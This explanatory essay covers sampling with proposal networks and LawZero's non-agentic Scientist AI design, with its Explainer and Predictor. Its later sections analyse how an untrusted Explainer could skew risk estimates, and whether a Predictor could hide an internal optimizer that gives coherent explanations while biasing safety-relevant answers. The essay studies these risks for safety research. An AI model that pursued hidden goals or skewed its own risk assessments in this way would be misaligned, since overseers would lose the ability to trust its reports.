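Training several networks independently helps only if they miss different parts of the target. In Xu's experiments on the 32-peak target, two versions of the same design differed in one training setting. One reached only one peak, and the other reached all 32 but in the wrong proportions. Networks trained on the same simulated cases, however, may miss the same parts. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) found that mode collapse became more severe as the physical system grew, so adding similar networks may help least on the problems where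 omissions are most likely.

Starting runs from known alternatives takes less computation and uses information from outside the network. Dax and colleagues did something similar for the black-hole merger GW151012. A standard sampler had given a slightly higher estimate of *Z* than their network, as would be expected if the network had missed part of the posterior. They trained a new proposal on a million draws from the standard sampler and repeated the importance sampling. The new estimate of log *Z* was −16,412.89, compared with −16,412.88 from the original network, each with an uncertainty of 0.01. This is good evidence that the network had not missed a region that the standard sampler had found. Dax and colleagues acknowledge that the test wasn't fully independent, and it couldn't reveal a region that both had missed.

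### What people can inspect

Besides reading the outer loop's rule and its record of candidates, people can add a hypothesis of their own. In the example, one exact calculation gives A a score of 0.06, twice that of B, which exposes the omission. They can then use the network to calculate its probability of proposing A, to see whether A was missing by bad luck or because the network almost never proposes it. Both tests take very little computation, but they work only for a hypothesis that someone has thought of.

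The record doesn't show why the network left A out. Too few similar training cases, mode collapse and an internal search that rejected A could all produce the same list of candidates. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to study the training process or experiment on the network's activations, as they did with Leela.

Designers can make some of the reasons for a proposal readable by writing part of the proposal program by hand. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka combine a conventional algorithm that looks for probable regions with a neural network that models the uncertainty around the algorithm's results. Their example is fitting a straight line to data with outliers. A person can see which region the algorithm chose and why, but not why the network spread its proposals around that region as it did. Training with the forward KL encourages the network to spread its proposals more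 widely where the algorithm tends to be wrong.

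## How do designs for a non-agentic scientist AI divide the work?

Scientist AI is a proposal for a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but has no goals of its own. In its latest version, one neural network proposes explanations and another evaluates them. A sampler with a proposal network divides the work similarly, but it can score candidates with a fixed formula instead of a trained network. In Scientist AI, the choice of explanations can therefore change the answer, however long the system runs.

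The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop the idea. In January, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "very confident" that it is possible to build AI systems without hidden goals.

### Why the designers set MCMC aside

In an early essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposed that an AI should reject an action if any plausible theory predicts that the action would cause major harm. To follow this rule, the AI needs a posterior distribution over theories. Bengio wrote that MCMC could in principle provide one, but he preferred a trained network because it could exploit regularities among the huge number of possible theories.

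The essay treats missing theories as the most serious kind of error. If a theory with a posterior probability of 5% predicts that a chemical mixture will explode, a network that misses the theory may confidently approve the mixture. Including an implausible theory would usually just make the system too cautious.

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a design in which a world model generates causal theories with probability proportional to prior times likelihood. An inference machine answers questions by approximating an average over those theories.

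They rejected MCMC for this job as slow and inaccurate, partly because its chains have trouble moving between modes. Their inference machine is a neural network that learns from cases simulated by the world model, so only computing power limits the amount of training data. The network can miss modes too, and they compare training it to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They suggest giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, but this doesn't help with a theory that nobody has proposed.

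The 2025 design drops MCMC but keeps a form of outer loop, because it still allows extra computation at run time. The network's immediate answer may be incoherent, so the system can first generate explanations, arguments and proofs, and use them to refine the probability. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the tree search in AlphaGo.

They also use the inference machine to help score the theories. Calculating a theory's likelihood often involves too many unstated possibilities to add up, so the network may have to estimate it. They expect the estimates to be too low for theories that are hard to compute with, so the system would favor chemistry over quantum equations for large molecules. But the network's errors then become part of the target distribution, as with the faulty surrogate earlier.

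### The Explainer and the Predictor

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide the system into a generator, which suggests hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator, which assigns probabilities. Only the estimator has to be neutral. They argue that misleading or self-serving arguments from the generator do no harm if the estimator can evaluate them impartially.

They compare this to proof systems, in which a simple, trusted verifier can make good use of advice from a powerful, untrusted prover. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a proof verifier follows fixed rules and has no gaps in training to exploit, whereas the estimator is a neural network and may have exploitable weaknesses, as KataGo's did.

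*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Its two networks are called the Explainer and the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement *y* is true in a context *x*. It can answer directly, or the Explainer can first propose other statements that bear on the question. The Predictor then evaluates those statements, and the program averages the resulting answers. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch, which could justify more confidence than the Predictor's direct answer.

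| Version | Part that proposes | Part that judges |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | World model | Inference machine |
| March 2026 | Generator | Estimator |
| July 2026 | Explainer | Predictor |

The proposing component is responsible for less in the 2026 design than in the 2025 one. The 2025 world model had to generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability. In the 2026 design, the Explainer only has to choose relevant statements, and the Predictor supplies all the probabilities. The 2026 paper describes the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

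The designers do specify one part of what the Explainer proposes. Most text in the training data appears as a record that somebody said something, for example that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. When a question involves such a record, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its statements, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true, not just whether people make it. The Explainer still chooses all the other statements.

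### When the choice of explanation changes the answer

The 2026 paper describes the average in words. For a single proposed statement *z*, which may be true or false, the calculation relies on a basic rule of probability:

$$Q(y \mid x) = \sum_z Q(z \mid x)\,Q(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *Q* stands for the Predictor's probabilities. If they are coherent, meaning they obey the rules of probability, the two sides are equal for every possible *z*, so the Explainer's choice can't affect the answer.

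A trained network's probabilities may not be coherent. Suppose an AI agent plans to start a pump, and the Predictor has to estimate the chance of a leak.

| Statement proposed by the Explainer | Chance that it is true | Chance of a leak if true | Chance of a leak if false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | | | | 5% |
| The valve is corroded | 30% | 40% | 10% | 19% |
| An engineer inspected the valve this month | 80% | 1% | 11% | 3% |

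The second answer is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%. It contradicts the direct answer, because the chance of both corrosion and a leak would be 12%, more than the 5% chance of a leak from any cause. If the program blocks actions with a risk above 10%, it will allow the pump to start unless the Explainer mentions corrosion.

More computation doesn't settle the disagreement. In the 2026 design, the program uses the Predictor's probabilities to sample whether each proposed statement is true. With 100 samples, the answer for the corrosion statement would typically be within about 1.4 percentage points of 19%. More samples would bring it closer to 19%, even if 19% is wrong.

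The program can also average over several statements. If the Explainer proposes the two statements equally often, the answer is 11%. If it proposes the inspection nine times out of ten, the answer is 4.6%. The rate at which the Explainer proposes a statement therefore acts as a weight on the answer. Importance sampling removes this effect by dividing by the proposal probability.

If the Predictor were perfectly coherent, averaging over the Explainer's explanations would only reproduce the Predictor's direct answer. Extra computation can therefore improve the answer only when the Predictor's probabilities conflict, and those are also the only cases where the Explainer can distort it.

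The 19% estimate is better than the 5% estimate only if the Predictor's estimates are more accurate for the smaller questions than for the original one. This seems likely for a proof, because each step is easier to check than the whole. It is less certain for a long chain of doubtful claims. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right given the earlier ones, the whole chain has about a 60% chance of being right. If the Predictor overrates each step at 99%, its estimate for the chain will be about 90%.

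The Explainer's training could make this worse. The 2025 paper suggested rewarding short explanations that reduce a prediction's uncertainty. If designers measured uncertainty by how far the answer was from 0% or 100%, the inspection statement would earn a higher reward than the corrosion statement, even if corrosion mattered more. A simple precaution would be to try many statements and report the range of answers. A range of 3% to 19% would be a clear warning, but it would appear only if the Explainer proposed statements that led to different answers.

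Training is supposed to remove such conflicts. The 2026 paper requires a training objective that reaches its minimum only when the Predictor matches the exact posterior, which is coherent. However, Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor never to represent a fully consistent distribution in practice. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A Predictor that gave 3% with every choice of statement would pass all these comparisons even if the evidence supported 19%. At run time, the program has no separate formula for the target distribution to check the answer against.

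### Theories as programs, with a separate score

Other researchers have a language model propose theories but use separate methods to calculate how well those theories fit the data. In *Large Language Bayes* (2025), Justin Domke has a language model read an informal description of a problem and write many possible statistical models as programs. Standard inference methods, including MCMC, then compute each program's predictions and estimate how probable the data are under it. The final answer averages the predictions, weighted by these estimates.

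Suppose a machine has failed on 6 of the last 20 days. One program sets the daily chance of failure at 10%, and another sets it at 30%. The data are about 22 times more probable under the second program. If the language model writes the first program nine times out of ten, the second still gets 71% of the weight, and the predicted chance of failure tomorrow is 24%.

The language model's tendencies matter in this design too, because they act as a prior over theories, but evidence can overcome them. If the machine had failed on 12 of 40 days, the 30% program would get 98% of the weight. A designer could also give both programs the same prior by dividing each one's weight by the language model's probability of writing it. With the original 20 days of data, this would raise the 30% program's weight to 96%. The pump example has no evidence like the failure record to counteract the Explainer's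 preference for the inspection statement.

The weak point of explicit scoring is the estimate of how probable the data are under each program, which is the program's normalizing constant *Z*. Here *Z* can be calculated exactly, but for a complicated program a sampler may miss much of it. If the sampler found only a tenth of *Z* for the 30% program, that program's weight would fall from 71% to 19%. Scientist AI's estimates of likelihood can have the same bias against theories that are hard to compute with, but a person can check the sampler by rerunning it with more particles or using a different method.

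*Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to rules written in English. A language model proposes rules, and a particle method reweights and revises them as new experimental results arrive. In a game about finding a hidden rule, this method recovered the true rule more accurately than earlier methods that used language models to generate and revise hypotheses. An English rule has to be interpreted before a program can test it. If a language model interprets the rule and misreads it, the mistake affects the rule's score.

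Writing theories as programs doesn't guarantee that the weights come from data. In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, Garg, Israel and colleagues (2026) have a language model write one program, then produce variations of it by redrawing digits and operators using the probabilities the model gave them. For example, a model asked to add the smallest positive even number and the smallest prime wrote 0 + 2, and redrawing the first digit can correct this to 2 + 2. The method raised accuracy by up to 7% with no additional calls to the model.

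The redrawn programs follow the language model's own distribution only if the later parts of a program don't depend on the parts that change. Even then, the weights reflect the probabilities the model assigns. In the experiments, a verifier outside the sampler checked the answers by scoring all the candidates.

Explicit scoring is more trustworthy when a theory makes numerical predictions and people have data to test them. LawZero wants a system that can judge almost any factual statement, including ones about a person's intentions or the long-term effects of an action. Few such statements come with a likelihood a program can calculate. That is a good reason to use a learned judge, but doing so gives up explicit scoring, the sampler's main protection.

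### Could the Predictor contain a hidden search?

Internal search would clearly be useful to the Explainer, because it has to find a few helpful statements among an enormous number of possible ones. LawZero's safety argument depends mostly on the Predictor, because it does not assume that the Explainer is trustworthy.

The Predictor could also develop an internal optimizer with its own goal. The designers try to prevent this through consequence invariance, which means never rewarding or selecting a Predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning based on those effects, and even choosing between saved versions of the network by their accuracy after release.

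A mathematical version of this condition requires the Predictor to treat certain equally probable futures alike. In an example from the 2026 paper, published predictions push a marker left or right along a line. A Predictor that meets the condition can't steer the marker towards a point on one side, because it would have to pull equally towards the mirror image of that point. It could still steer the marker towards the centre. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to have this symmetry, because a partly trained Predictor will almost certainly violate it.

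Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

When randomly initialized Predictors are grouped by training loss, *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof only applies this limit to each group and averages over the groups, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are actually small.

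Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They give the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If each mistake were made by 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01<sup>10,000</sup>, or 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

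They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence is a poor assumption for neural networks, because a single learned feature can affect thousands of answers. If one Predictor in a million generally underrated psychological harm, and this made it approve all the harmful replies, the share would be at least one in a million. The 2026 paper recognizes the related problem that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes had little effect on the training loss.

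Researchers can't easily measure *R* either. Randomly initialized networks almost never have losses as low as trained ones, so drawing random networks would provide no examples at the losses that matter most. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors and looking for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would show that the claimed value of *R* was too low, but finding none wouldn't prove that *R* was small.

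They answer the worry about inner optimizers by arguing that the Predictor has to make the same coordinated mistakes whether a hidden optimizer or an ordinary error causes the harm, so the same limit applies. If the assumptions about *C* and *R* hold, the theorem supports the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare, but it doesn't rule out search inside the Predictor.

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly argues that agentic predictors occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible predictors. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a network to report what it has learned. The 2026 paper accepts that the design only partly solves this problem. The Predictor might contain knowledge it can't express in statements, and a hidden optimizer might give coherent explanations while biasing the answers that matter for safety.

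Bengio and colleagues respond that such an optimizer would either show up in the explanations or make coordinated mistakes that raise the training loss. They require training to include a minimum share of questions about harm. But mistakes on a small share of those questions would barely raise the average loss, just as rare omissions barely affect the training of a proposal network.

The 2025 paper gives two other reasons to expect few hidden goals. A theory that contains them takes longer to describe, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable. A network with limited computing power would also become less accurate if it used some of that power for secret plans. These arguments are reasonable against goals that don't help with prediction, but much weaker against internal search that improves the network's predictions or explanations.

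### Objections to the plan

The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, reports two main objections from critics. One is that the approach would be less technically solid in practice than on paper. The other is that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading AI systems are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match.

The 2026 paper gives some support to both. It sets out requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm or test the assumption that the Predictor will understand statements as people intend them. The full design also requires training the Predictor from scratch, because a language model that has learned to imitate people may have picked up their goals, so LawZero can't save money by starting with an existing model. The 2025 plan did include a cheaper first step of adapting an existing language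 model to estimate the risks of other systems' actions.

Another difficulty is that even unlimited observational data can be consistent with several causal models, as Bengio's early essay notes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that their system would average over equally good theories and would not run experiments on its own initiative to choose between them. This is safer than an AI that does, but could make the system slower to learn. The 2025 paper proposes a separate network that suggests informative experiments for people to carry out, after another copy of Scientist AI has checked them for danger.

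The safety theorem also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computation, from deliberate misuse, or from agents that use the Predictor. Wiblin reports that Bengio has since extended the design and believes that the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The July 2026 paper leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

Even an exact posterior might not be safe enough. The program withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by more than a set limit, but many smaller increases can add up. If 100 answers each raised the log odds by 0.05, and the increases added together, a risk of one in 1,000 would grow to 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate check on the total risk from all the answers.
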